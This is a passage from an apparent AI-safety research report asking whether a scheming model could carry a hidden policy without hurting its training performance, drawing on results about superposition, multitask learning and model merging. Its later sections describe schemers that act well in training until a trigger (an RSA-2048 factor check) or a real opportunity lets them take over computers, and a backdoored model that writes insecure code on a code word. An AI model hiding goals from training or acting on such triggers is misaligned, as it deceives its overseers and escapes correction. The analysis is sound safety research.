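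The supermask results are more informative about how to find the right key. In the test with 2,500 tasks, the system had to infer which mask to use. It blended all the masks equally, ran a single image through the blended network and measured the entropy of the output, which is low when the network is confident. It then used one gradient to find the mask whose share, if increased, would lower the entropy fastest. It picked that mask because a mask usually gives confident answers only on its own task.

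A schemer would also have to infer its context, but this is easy with scrambled digits because each scrambling looks different. Wortsman and colleagues report that the method has limits on harder and less uniform tasks, and that it fails when a network is confident on inputs from the wrong task.

### How many circuits fit

Packing experiments on particular networks don't show how many models could fit in principle. *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post by Bushnaq and Mendel, addresses this question for small networks, which it calls circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel argued that the number of circuits that fit depends on how many weights the circuits have in total, not on how many neurons. They later found that the mathematics contained mistakes and that errors grew too quickly from layer to layer.

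*Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected version. Suppose the large network has D neurons in each layer, every circuit has d, and at most z circuits are active on any one input. The number of circuits that fit is then at most about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, this is 62,500 circuits if only one is active at a time and 2,500 if five are. If each circuit had neurons of its own, only 250 would fit. The number of separate features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, so computing with features takes far more room than storing them.

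The limit has two sources. The first is storage, because the circuits together cannot take more bits to specify than the network's weights can hold, however they are packed. The second is noise, which is why the limit falls as more circuits become active at once.

In the construction, several neurons of the large network stand in for each neuron of a circuit, and each of them also serves many other circuits. Averaging over these stand-ins recovers the circuit's value. When a circuit is active, some of its signal leaks into silent circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the silent circuits' weights pass the leak on, and some of it returns to the active circuits. The typical size of this noise, relative to the signal, is about

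√(zTd²/D²)

To keep it from building up, a silent circuit must ignore small inputs.

T counts every circuit, active or not, because an inactive circuit's weights stay in the network. By this formula, a hidden policy that never acts in training would still disturb the aligned-looking policy slightly. In one layer, the circuits have Td² weights and the network has D². If z = 1 and the circuits' weights come to 1 per cent of the network's, the noise is √0.01 = 0.10. An inactive policy a tenth as large as all those circuits together would raise it to √0.011, or about 0.105, though this stretches the formula, which assumes circuits of equal size. With enough spare neurons, the hidden policy could use its own neurons and add no noise.

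The formula describes very wide networks, but *Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction at a practical size, in a 1,000-neuron-wide network with hand-set weights. The network held 557 circuits of width 4, about twice as many as would fit with separate neurons. When a signal switched a circuit on, the circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector in every layer by an angle specific to that circuit. With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than a fixed guess for four of the five rotations, but every one of the 557 circuits did so for only the first two. Once the noise was large enough to switch on inactive circuits, those circuits added more noise, which switched on others. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that fitting many more circuits would be very hard, although the formula allows over a hundred times as many.

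Other constructions have different limits. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), extra layers correct errors as they arise, so a network of width d can imitate a deep circuit of width about d^1.5 if few of the circuit's units are active at once. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a design with no noise, but its author says it works with only one active circuit at a time.

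### Packing without an engineer

One network can hold two unrelated policies and lose only a point or two of accuracy, if it has spare capacity and a key. In such a network premise 2 is true, because the policies share weights, but premise 3 is barely true. However, the tasks in these experiments were small. Sorting digits or photographs into a fixed set of classes takes far less capacity than planning over months without getting caught, and these experiments don't show whether large language models have as much spare capacity as VGG-16 did.

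Engineers also arranged the packing. Mallya and Lazebnik decided when to prune and which weights to freeze, and Cheung and colleagues chose the keys and applied them in every layer. An ordinary network would have to compute its key from the input and use some of its own units to apply it. In the trained examples, each task also had its own loss, which a hidden policy does not have.

Some evidence suggests that training can arrange circuits by itself when the loss rewards all of them. A researcher who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2* trained small networks to perform many computations. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate the noise that builds up over several layers, each circuit came to use only a few neurons, as the theory predicts. This did not happen without the added noise. She calls the work very preliminary.

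Large models may not contain many independent circuits. In early results on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, one author of *Rotations in Superposition* found that the number of simple circuit pieces seldom exceeded the number of neurons in a layer. He doubts that any current model approaches the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. The post suggests that models instead use general circuits for several tasks. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" can share the neurons that produce "Paris". If so, a hidden policy would be more likely to reuse the circuits for honest work than to exist alongside them as a separate model.

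## Reinforcement learning policies that serve many goals

The planner in the toy warehouse assistant received its goal as a list of numbers, so changing the list changed what it worked towards. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning also trains real networks to take their goals as input.

Many reinforcement learning systems learn a value function V(s), which estimates the future reward an agent can expect from state s, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks actions that lead to states of high value. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) add the goal g as a second input, so one network learns V(s, g) for every goal. Suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered squares gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and each step after the first multiplies that reward by 0.9. From square 4, V(4, 5) = 1 and V(4, 7) = 0.81. The network needs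 the same knowledge of the corridor to estimate both values.

One version of the network turns the state into a list of n numbers, φ(s), and the goal into another, ψ(g). The value is their inner product:

V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g)

In a maze of 100 squares, any of which can be the goal, there are 10,000 values to learn, one for each pairing of the agent's position with a goal. If a list of seven numbers is enough to describe each position and each goal, 1,400 numbers can represent all these values, with only seven specific to each goal. In Schaul and colleagues' small grid worlds, lists of seven gave about 90 per cent of the best possible performance, on a scale where random moves score zero. Longer lists made the value estimates more accurate but hardly improved the agent's behaviour.

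### Learning from failed attempts

An agent with a distant goal can fail for a long time before it earns any reward. Hindsight experience replay, introduced in 2017, turns these failures into training data. Suppose a warehouse robot tries to reach shelf 9 but ends up at shelf 4. It records the goal and each step's state, action and reward, and every reward is zero. The method changes the recorded goal to shelf 4 and recalculates the rewards. The last step now earns 1, so the robot can learn from the trip as a successful attempt to reach shelf 4.

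This works because the goal does not affect how the world responds to an action, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains. Turning left takes the robot to the same place whichever shelf it is looking for. The method needs a rule that gives the reward for any goal and an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

One trip can therefore train the agent on many goals, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that the agent need not try every action separately for each goal. The order of the new goals also helps. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), they start out easy enough to reach by random movement and gradually get closer to the goals the agent was meant to reach. If the way to shelf 9 leads past shelf 4, an agent that learns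 to reach shelf 4 has learned part of the trip to shelf 9.

Relabelling can also teach an agent to reach goals it was never assigned. For example, a robot whose developers send it only to shelf 9 might still learn the way to shelf 4.

### When early success crowds out other tasks

Early progress on one task can also delay the others, because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show how with an agent that faces two situations and has two possible actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, action 2 earns it in the second, and the wrong action earns nothing. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts correctly in each situation. The agent has one weight for each situation and a third, shared weight that favours one action over the other in both. With very small gradient steps,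 the probabilities change at the rates

J₁: 2a² − ab
J₂: 2b² − ab

where a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). The term ab comes from the shared weight. The cosine between the two gradients is always −0.5.

If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₁ falls at about 0.006. The agent acts correctly in the first situation only one time in ten, so it gets little reward to learn from there, and the second situation determines how the shared weight changes. If a teacher supplied the correct action every time, as in supervised learning, J₁ would rise at about 0.12 from the same starting point, even though the gradients conflict just as much.

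Once the agent has nearly mastered the second situation, that gradient fades and J₁ can recover, but J₁ may be very low by then. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, total performance improves over 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5, which appears as a plateau on a graph of performance over time.

Schaul and colleagues ran simulations that started from low performance. In a fifth of the runs, total performance was at some point rising at a rate of 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, the agents typically mastered about three and then learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The problem disappeared when the researchers trained a separate network for each situation, or when they kept the shared network but either had the agent choose actions at random during training or used supervised learning.

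The agent eventually masters both situations with its three weights, so a shortage of capacity does not cause these plateaus. Schaul and colleagues suspect that plateaus occur in games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where eating pellets and avoiding ghosts may interfere, but they note that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus.

A hidden policy that never acts in training receives no reward and produces no data, so it cannot displace the aligned-looking policy in this way.

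### One agent for many games and robots

In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) compared agents that learn many tasks with agents of the same design that learn only one. Each agent has a critic, which estimates the value of actions. The agents for simulated robots also have an actor, which chooses the actions, while those for video games usually take the action with the highest estimated value. The network receives a list of 32 learned numbers that identifies the task.

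On 26 Atari video games, the average score was 0.849 for one agent that learned them all and 0.667 for separate agents, where 1 is human performance. But the joint agent scored lower on 15 of the 26 games. (One of the 15 is doubtful, because the separate agent's score for Ms. Pac-Man is identical to its score for another game and looks like a misprint.) These six games show how widely the results varied:

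| Game | Human | Separate agent | Joint agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 12.1 | −0.1 | 45.1 |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 11,887 | 18,021 |
| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 79,277 | 94,607 |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 960 | 105 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 3,644 | 1,184 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 4,781 | 1,955 |

Boxing alone accounts for about 0.14 of the joint agent's 0.18 lead in the average. Negative transfer was therefore common in these games, though a shortage of capacity may not be the cause. In the study's multitask runs, a joint agent with 20 tasks takes only a twentieth as many gradient steps as 20 separate agents combined. Its batches are four times as large, but each task still gets much less training.

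Joint training did better on simulated robots. On 20 tasks for a humanoid robot with hands, the joint agent matched the best single-task agents with 40 times fewer gradient steps. On nine easier humanoid tasks, separate agents stopped improving once their networks reached about 64 million weights, while the joint agent was still improving beyond 250 million. A joint agent with a separate output part for each task did worse than separate agents in small networks but better in large ones. The share of conflicting gradients also fell as the networks grew, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' vision models.

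Larger networks improved performance only with a suitable design. With a standard critic, performance fell as the network grew. Nauman and colleagues added layers that keep activations in a stable range and rescaled the rewards so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate training.

Two other studies show that larger networks can handle more tasks, but neither compares those networks with single-task agents. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on 10 or 50 tasks. A plain network matched or beat specialised multitask designs with the same number of weights, although further growth brought diminishing returns. With ten tasks, shrinking the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 200 made little difference, but shrinking the critic's layers clearly hurt performance. Choosing good actions for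 ten tasks evidently takes less capacity than learning how good each action is.

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues trained one agent on 200 tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games. Its performance rose steadily with size. They also trained it to predict the next state and reward, which gave it more to learn from than reward alone. A version without the part that learned from these predictions had many more inactive units in its critic and did worse in three of four groups of tasks. A network can therefore perform poorly while much of its capacity is unused, so poor performance alone does not show that the network is too small.

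### Mixing problems for language models

Researchers have also trained language models by reinforcement learning on several kinds of problem at once. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports average scores for mixtures of mathematics, programming and logic puzzles:

| Training problems | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
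| Mathematics, code and puzzles | 49.75 | 73.63 | 49.73 |

The code score varied by less than 1.5 points, so the other subjects had little effect on it. Adding puzzles to mathematics and code raised the mathematics average, but the score on one mathematics test fell by 10 points while another rose by 13. The clearest harm was to puzzle performance, which hardly improved when the model trained on puzzles and code without mathematics. The paper attributes this to the code.

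*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several subjects, using 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. It was better on average, but if each model were equally likely to do better on any of the 27 problems where they differed, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 would occur over 40 per cent of the time.

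In *CogEvol* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to make slides and web pages from batches split evenly between the two tasks. It scored 74.1 on slides and 59.0 on web pages. Training on the tasks in separate stages gave 76.8 on slides, measured right after the slide stage, and 61.7 on web pages. *CogEvol* attributes the gap to each task getting only half of the mixed training, which would slow learning even if the tasks did not compete for capacity. The tasks' rewards were on different scales, but this did no harm because the training method, GRPO, scores each answer only against other answers to the same prompt.

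The usual alternative to mixing is to train on one subject after another, and the results depend on the order. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a model trained on mathematics before science scored 2.5 points higher on science than one trained on science alone, while a model trained on mathematics after science scored 12.9 points lower. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trained models on three families of puzzles in turn, and accuracy on an earlier family fell once training moved to the next. The paper's joint training method did better on each model's worst task.

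Zhu and colleagues saw much less forgetting. They trained language models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights in stages, using reinforcement learning, and compared them with models trained on a single task. Across six tests, the staged models scored at most 2 points lower and up to 4 points higher than the single-task models. These studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear why only some of them found substantial forgetting.

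### Swapping the goal

The agents that learn many goals support part of the argument from shared competence. Seven numbers represent a goal in the grid worlds, and 32 represent a task in Nauman and colleagues' agents, while the rest of the network holds knowledge that can be used for every goal or task. Adding a different goal to such a network need not reduce the capacity available for the others.

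But a short list of numbers is useful only if the network has learned to act on it, and the networks in these experiments usually learned this by training on the goal itself. A hidden goal would get no such training, so the closest evidence comes from tests with goals that the researchers left out of training.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues trained a network with a random half of the squares in a one-room world as goals, and it also handled the other half fairly well. In a four-room maze, they left out every goal in the fourth room. The network reached only 24 per cent of the best possible performance on those goals, although it had encountered the room's squares as states. Further training can quickly close such gaps. In another grid world, an already trained network needed 1,000 examples to perform well on new goals, while a network trained from scratch needed 100,000.

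Obando-Ceron and colleagues gave their agent 28 new tasks after it had trained on 200 others. Its average score on the new tasks was 0.13 before any training on them and 0.62 after 200,000 training steps on each.

A robot hand in Nauman and colleagues' study did much better. After learning to manipulate 85 objects, it succeeded over 90 per cent of the time with 29 new ones, without any change to its network's weights. For each new object, the researchers only chose the best of the 85 lists of numbers that represented the training tasks. A list chosen at random also worked fairly well, so the new objects probably needed much the same movements as the old ones.

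A hidden goal might be close to the goals of the model's honest work. For example, a model that has learned to rent and manage servers for its users would need few new skills to do so for itself. A goal that requires unfamiliar behaviour would be more like the fourth room. It could still take up very little of the network and leave the training loss unchanged, but the model would pursue it badly.

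## Merging separately fine-tuned language models

A network can also gain a second behaviour through model merging, without being trained on both behaviours together. Developers fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on different tasks, then combine the two sets of weights by arithmetic. Unlike the models stored under separate keys, a merged model has no key for selecting one set of changes, so both sets act on every input.

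Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define the task vector of task t as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

The merged model is the starting weights plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σₜ λₜ τₜ

Usually all the tasks share one value of λ, which developers choose by testing the merged model on held-out data. With n models and λ = 1/n, merging is the same as averaging the models' weights.

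Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on eight tasks such as classifying satellite pictures and traffic signs. Merging two of the resulting models kept 98.9 per cent of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 per cent. Subtraction worked too. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting that task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 per cent and hardly affected its predictions of ordinary text. (Removing a hidden policy this way would require its task vector, and so examples of the hidden behaviour to train on.)

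### Why adding weights can work

For a small change τ in the weights, the output changes almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Functions of this linear form make up the network's tangent space at θ₀, where the effects of several task vectors add up. But for a merge to work, task B's vector must also leave the output on task A's inputs unchanged, and vice versa. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard call this property weight disentanglement in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023).

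The small network with output w + vc, from the start of this report, shows the difference. The correct output is 3 on task A, where c = 0, and 1 on task B, where c = 1. Suppose both weights start at zero. Gradient steps on task A change only w, while steps on task B change w and v equally.

| How the vectors were made | Vector for A | Vector for B | Sum | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
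| Ordinary fine-tuning | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 9 |
| Each vector affects only its own task | (3, −3) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four vectors solves its own task perfectly. The first pair merges badly because each vector also changes the output on the other task. A smaller λ helps, but even the best value, about 0.51, leaves a total loss of about 2.6. The network has enough weights for both tasks and is exactly linear in them, so neither a lack of capacity nor curvature causes this loss.

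Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that merging makes use of the nonlinearity of real networks. When they applied the task vectors of eight fine-tuned CLIP models to a linear approximation of CLIP, the merged model's average accuracy fell from 71.4 to 57.1 per cent. They then fine-tuned the linear approximation on each task, and merging those models gave 76.5 per cent. The new vectors interfered less with one another, so the merged model reached 85.4 per cent of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 76.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

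Weight disentanglement appeared in pretrained models but not in networks with random weights, so pretraining must produce some of it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that it can also come from how developers construct the task vectors, as in the second row of the table.

### Opposite signs and small changes

Suppose fine-tuning changed a certain weight by +0.4 in one model and by −0.3 in the other. Averaging the two models leaves a change of +0.05, which is an eighth of the change made for the first task and in the wrong direction for the second.

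Weight changes that have no benefit can still cause harm when two fine-tuned models are averaged. If the first model changed a weight by 0.40 and the second changed it by only 0.02, without any benefit, the average change is 0.21, and the first task loses almost half of its change.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, propose a method that addresses both problems:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping the largest changes, typically the top 20 per cent, and setting the rest to zero.
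2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have this sign.

The merged model's weights are the starting weights plus λ times the result. If both changes in the first example survive trimming, their sum is +0.1, so the merge uses the positive sign and the merged change is +0.4. In the second example, trimming removes the 0.02 and the merged change is again +0.4. The merge now keeps the first task's full change, but in the first example it discards the second task's change to that weight.

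Trimming is fairly safe, because the fine-tuned models performed about as well with only the largest fifth of their changes. Sign voting can do harm when changes with opposite signs are both needed. The second pair of vectors in the table needs both changes to v, but sign voting without trimming would keep −3 and discard +1, so the output on task B would be 0 instead of 1.

Yadav and colleagues compared merged models with separate models and with one model trained on all the tasks together. The table gives average scores in per cent. T5, a language model, was tested on seven tasks, and the two CLIP models were tested on eight image tasks.

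| Model | Separate models | Joint training | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 76.9 |
| CLIP, smaller | 90.5 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 73.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 94.2 | 93.5 | 79.6 | 86.0 |

TIES scored 8 to 17 points below the separate models, while joint training scored at most 1.6 points below them and scored higher in one case. A single network of the same size could therefore perform all the tasks almost as well as separate networks, so most of the loss from merging came from how the weights were combined.

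In another experiment that supports this, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights in a 3-billion-weight language model on 11 tasks. TIES scored 66.4 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the separate models and 73.1 for joint training. When they took the signs from the jointly trained model instead of a vote, the merged score rose to 72.0. The separately trained changes contained nearly everything a good shared model needed, but the vote often chose the wrong sign.

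### Model size and the number of models

These models are small by current standards. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1 to 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned each size on eight kinds of language task, starting either from the pretrained model or from a version already trained to follow instructions. The table shows the merged model's score as a share of the separate models' scores, with a single λ for all the task vectors.

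| Weights | Pretrained start, 2 models | Pretrained start, 8 models | Instruction-tuned start, 2 models | Instruction-tuned start, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 24 billion | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 64 billion | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Larger models lost less performance in every column, and merging eight models lowered performance more than merging two. Whether the models started from an instruction-tuned or a pretrained model mattered more than their size. Eight merged instruction-tuned models with 1 billion weights each kept more of their performance than two merged pretrained models with 64 billion each. Training an instruction-tuned model jointly on all eight tasks scored between 0.96 and 0.99 at every size. Even at 64 billion weights, merging eight models caused a loss that joint training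 mostly avoided.

At 64 billion weights, the instruction-tuned merges scored 0.91 with four models, 0.90 with six and 0.93 with eight. Each figure averages only three random choices of tasks, so small differences mean little. Plain averaging, TIES and two other methods all scored 0.93 with eight models, so the choice of method no longer mattered at that size. The researchers suggest that large models have far more weights than the limited fine-tuning data require, which leaves less interference for the special methods to remove.

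A later study seems to contradict the finding that more models cause more harm. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Their fine-tuned models each specialised in one of nine domains, including algebra, physics and code. The average loss of a merge of k models with N weights each followed

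L = L* + B/N^β + A/(N^γ (k + b))

so the loss fell as k grew. But Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over all nine domains, whichever models they had merged. A merge of two models therefore faced seven domains that neither had trained on, and each added model brought in a new domain. The PaLM-2 scores in the table cover only the tasks of the models in each merge, so they bear more directly on whether a second behaviour harms the first.

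Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. With all nine models merged, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. Part of that fall is due to size alone, since larger models have a lower loss even without merging. The PaLM-2 figures are better evidence because they compare each merged model with separate models of the same size.

### Merges that fall below the starting model

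Merging can still fail badly in models with several billion weights. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged 22 combinations of models from four families, and seven ended up far below the model from which the specialists had started. One of the failures combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights:

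| Model | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing Python functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8% | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Coding specialist | 82.4% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Scaled average of task vectors | 23.0% | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| TIES | 65.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% |
| PRISM | 82.4% | 30.2% | 51.2% |

Lee and colleagues' own method, PRISM, averages the task vectors, then shrinks every change in a layer by the same amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero. The amount depends on how much the specialists disagree in that layer. In the merges that would otherwise have failed most clearly, PRISM's average scores were about equal to the starting model's, so it may prevent collapse largely by discarding most of what the specialists learned. Its score in competition mathematics is far below the specialist's.

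The researchers measure interference by the variance of the changes across models. For two models with changes of +0.4 and −0.3, the mean square is 0.125 and the square of the average is 0.0025, so the variance is 0.1225. Averaging the changes removes 98 per cent of the mean square. A score based on this variance and on λ flagged five of the seven failed merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. They then fixed the threshold and correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 further merges.

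The specialists' changes had opposite signs no more often in the merges that failed than in those that succeeded. This casts doubt on sign conflict as a general explanation of harm, although sign voting did improve the results for T5. In the two-weight network, too, the vectors that merged perfectly had opposite signs on v, while those that merged badly had no sign conflict.

Training the separate models for longer also makes merging worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, a 2025 study, compared language models fine-tuned for 256 and for 2,048 steps. The extra steps raised the models' average accuracy from 78.2 to 81.9 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of every merge by at least 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same effect with two models, one specialised in Japanese web text and the other in biomedical abstracts. Further training at a higher learning rate improved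 each model in its own domain but made their plain average collapse. Each model had moved further from the shared starting point, and nothing in its training kept its changes compatible with the other's.

### Changes that take account of other tasks

If incompatible changes cause the harm, training that makes them compatible should reduce it. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Not To Interfere* by training each fine-tuned model further before the merge. The model had to keep its predictions on its own task and match the original pretrained model's predictions on inputs from the other tasks. In the two-weight network, these two requirements give exactly the vectors (3, −3) and (0, 1).

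One experiment started with an image model that read house numbers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and added the task vectors of seven other tasks at full strength. Accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent, but only to 94.9 per cent when adapted versions of those vectors were added instead. Both tests used the same network size and kept the house-number model's own changes the same, so most of the original loss was avoidable. In language models, the adaptation gave a smaller benefit, improving on the best other method by up to 2.9 per cent.

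*USA* (2026) similarly points out that most merging methods can only rearrange changes from earlier training that did not take the merge into account. It proposes shaping those changes while each specialist is still being trained.

A schemer's two policies would have developed in the same weights. If the hidden policy disturbed the aligned-looking one, the training loss would rise, and gradient steps would adjust the weights to lower it. For example, the badly merged two-weight network has w = 3.5 and v = 0.5, and its loss on task A is 0.25. Further steps on task A alone bring w to 3 and that loss to zero. Merging leaves out these steps, so the losses it produces are probably larger than those a second policy would cause if the network had been trained with that policy present.

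The correction can remove harm only where the network has other weights that serve the trained task equally well, and a network short of capacity may have none. It also does nothing to protect the second behaviour. In the example, the same steps move the output on task B from 4 to 3.5, closer to the correct output of 1, but only because w happened to be too high. If someone added a hidden policy to a finished model by merging and then did no further training, the losses from merging would be a more direct guide.

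## Whether a scheming model is a two-task network

Experiments on negative transfer apply to a schemer only as far as it resembles a network that learned several tasks, and premise 1 of the argument against hidden policies assumes this resemblance. A schemer can behave in two ways, but two behaviors can come from a single rule. A thermostat, for example, heats a room in winter and cools it in summer by following one rule, which is to bring the room to 20 degrees.

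### Losses, mechanisms and behaviour

In multitask research, a network has two tasks if training reduces two losses, each on its own data. By this criterion a scheming model has only one task, because its hidden policy has no examples and no loss in training. The hidden policy therefore can't cause the harms that come from a second task's gradients. It can harm the model's honest work only if it takes capacity or computation from that work, or if the model misjudges an opportunity to scheme.

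However, the number of losses is a poor guide to what is inside a network. Sums written in numerals and sums written in words can have separate losses, yet Kisako and colleagues found that language models use similar circuits for both. An engineer can also give the toy warehouse assistant a second behaviour by raising one weight by hand, without computing any loss.

We could instead count mechanisms, and say that a network has two policies if it uses different units and weights for each. This is closer to what premise 3 needs, since only the parts that serve the hidden policy alone take capacity away from honest work. But mechanisms can partly overlap, and the measured overlap depends on the size of the components compared. If two behaviours share 90 per cent of their neurons, it is unclear whether they use one mechanism or two. It is more useful to ask how many weights, units and steps of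 computation the network could do without if it had no hidden policy.

The third option is to count behaviours, so that a network has two policies if it follows different rules in different contexts. This counts too many policies, because one can divide any rule into cases, as with the thermostat. It is also hard to apply to a schemer, which might behave exactly like an honest assistant on every input its developers have tried.

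### An employee, a chess program and a trained saboteur

Suppose an engineer does excellent work for her company while planning to leave with its designs as soon as a rival makes a good offer. The company rewards only her work. She uses the same knowledge for her job and her plan, and she behaves like a loyal colleague until the offer comes. She does not have two policies during that time under any of the three criteria, although she is scheming in the ordinary sense. She may still get less work done because she spends part of the day watching for offers and wondering what her manager suspects, and counting her policies does not measure that lost time.

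A chess program usually rates each possible move by looking ahead, then plays the move with the highest rating. A programmer could make it lose whenever the opponent opens in a certain way just by having it play the lowest-rated move in those games. The two behaviours are opposites, but they share almost all their code. To lose without arousing suspicion, the program would have to pick mistakes that a good player might make, which requires knowledge that a program built only to win does not need.

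Now suppose researchers train a language model to write insecure code when the prompt contains a certain code word, and secure code otherwise.

| Case | Separate losses | Separate mechanisms | Different behaviour by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | No | Hardly | Only once the offer comes |
| Chess program that loses on cue | No, if a programmer wrote the rule | One reversed choice | Yes |
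| Model with a code word | Yes | Unknown without looking inside | Yes |
| Schemer | No, in the training that it games | Depends on its structure | Only at a real opportunity |

The model with the code word is the clearest two-task network of the four, which limits what we can learn from it about schemers. If it writes secure code as well as a model without the code word, a network of that size can hold two policies. That would not show that ordinary training would produce the insecure policy, because this model was trained on examples of it. If the model writes worse code, the cause may be the gradients from the examples of insecure code, and a schemer's training would not contain such examples.

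### A switch

How much a hidden policy burdens a network depends on how the network produces it. The simplest structure is a switch, like the lamp in the toy warehouse assistant. The forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* presents such a schemer as a short program. The program first checks whether it is in the outside world, for example by looking for the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor in practice. If it finds the factors, it pursues a goal of its own; otherwise, it pursues what training rewards.

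The results on gating and packing apply most directly to this structure. Everything behind the switch takes up weights without lowering the training loss. The hidden branch may be only a second goal for the same planner, which could fit into a few dozen weights, or a separate set of skills. Even a separate set of skills can fit with little harm to the original task, since Mallya and Lazebnik packed three more image tasks into a network and lost one to three points on its first task. In a network that is too narrow, though, the weights with the lowest training loss would leave out the hidden branch, and weight decay could erode it at any width.

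### A single planner

A schemer could instead have one goal and one way of planning. Suppose the goal is to control as many computers as possible. The model works out that training would change it if it performed badly, so it does the task well and waits. When a real opportunity comes, the same planning leads it to take over the computers, so it doesn't need to switch between policies, just as the engineer didn't when the offer came.

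Results on competition between tasks have little bearing on a scheming model, because it contains no second policy to compete. A closer comparison is a goal-conditioned agent, in which the goal itself seems to take up very little of the network. The extra load on the network comes from the reasoning that leads from the goal to doing well at the task.

In a single planner, the hidden goal produces the good behaviour during training, whereas behind a switch it is idle. If weight decay weakened the planner's goal, performance would fall and gradient steps would tend to restore the goal. However, Carlsmith suggests that once the conclusion "do well in training" drives good behaviour, training might fix that conclusion in place and then remove the goal that led to it.

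It is uncertain whether language models are planners of this kind. At the time of the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, models did not really pursue coherent goals across contexts, so researchers studied covert actions as a simpler substitute. A commenter on the post about speed and simplicity objected that nobody knows how to train a general planner whose goals are separate from the rest of it. If a model's goals are tangled with its habits and rules of thumb, its planning skill may not transfer neatly from one goal to another.

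### A cast of characters

Pretraining on text by many authors teaches a language model to write in the voices of many different characters. Fine-tuning then trains it to usually respond to users as one of them, the helpful assistant. The other characters could include one that schemes.

No loss in fine-tuning trains the scheming character, but the pretraining loss trained something like it, because the pretraining data included text about liars. The character's features helped lower that loss, so they did not have to displace anything more useful. The relevant experiments are those that train one model on several kinds of writing, using mixtures of languages or tagged text, and those that train a model in stages, since fine-tuning on the assistant alone may erode the other characters.

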